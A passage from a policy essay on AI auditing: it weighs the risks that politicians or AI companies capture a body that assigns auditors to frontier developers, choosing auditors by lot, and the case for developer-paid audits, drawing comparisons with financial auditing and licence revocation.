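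Politicians could interfere with government testers or with a body that assigns auditors. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions will significantly erode neutral technical oversight by federal agencies, and it expects more partisan influence on those agencies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, September 2026) reported that some outside evaluators had faced attacks over their ties to effective altruism. Those ties can be a conflict of interest, but an administration that wanted gentler reports could also use them as an excuse to remove critics from the list of eligible auditors. Publishing the list, with written reasons for every removal, would make this harder to hide.

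Companies could also capture the body that assigns auditors. Koivula and Tlaie would have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, convene the founding members of their fund and provide its initial money. SB 813 requires the working groups that advise California to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers have useful knowledge, but their employers will be subject to the standards.

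People without such ties may be hard to find. Brundage's non-profit, AVERI, which promotes independent audits, has received donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). These donors may want more scrutiny, as Brundage says, but a neutral administrator would ideally have no such donors.

If developers gained influence over a central body that assigns auditors, they could compromise every audit, whereas a lenient auditor hired by a developer compromises only its own clients' audits. Choosing auditors by lot limits the damage because the body then controls only which firms are on the list. It could still fill the list with lenient firms, so someone outside the body needs to check the firms' work.

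### The defence of client-pays

The best practical argument for client-pays is speed. A developer can sign a contract this month, without waiting for a new agency or an agreement among rivals, and an auditor can hire staff as soon as it has the money. Anthropic gave much the same reason for funding its own evaluator. Client-pays also puts the cost on the companies that create the risk. And it lets auditors try different methods while AI systems are, as Krywko reports, changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

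Defenders can also point to financial auditing, where companies still pay for their own audits. Congress kept that arrangement after Enron but regulated it heavily. A listed company's audit committee, rather than its managers, must now hire and supervise the auditor, and the partner in charge must rotate off the client after five years. AI developers could copy the first rule by letting the independent board committee in the White House accord choose the auditor. That would help when managers want to hide something from the directors, but much less when both want to hide it from the public.

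Fathom relies on the threat of licence revocation to keep verifiers rigorous under the FRONTIER Act. Revocation works best when failures show up in use, for example if customers keep finding holes in safeguards that a verifier passed. It deters much less when the evidence stays with the developer, or when the first clear sign of failure would be a catastrophe.

Even some supporters of a market in verifiers think it suits some risks better than others. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls for compulsory verification of catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and a voluntary system for ordinary harms to people and property. It accepts that competition fits the voluntary part more naturally and leaves open whether there should be one verifier or many. Assigned auditors would be most useful for the compulsory part, where outsiders would find it hardest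 to check whether an auditor had left something out. A small panel might be enough, since only a few developers would be involved.
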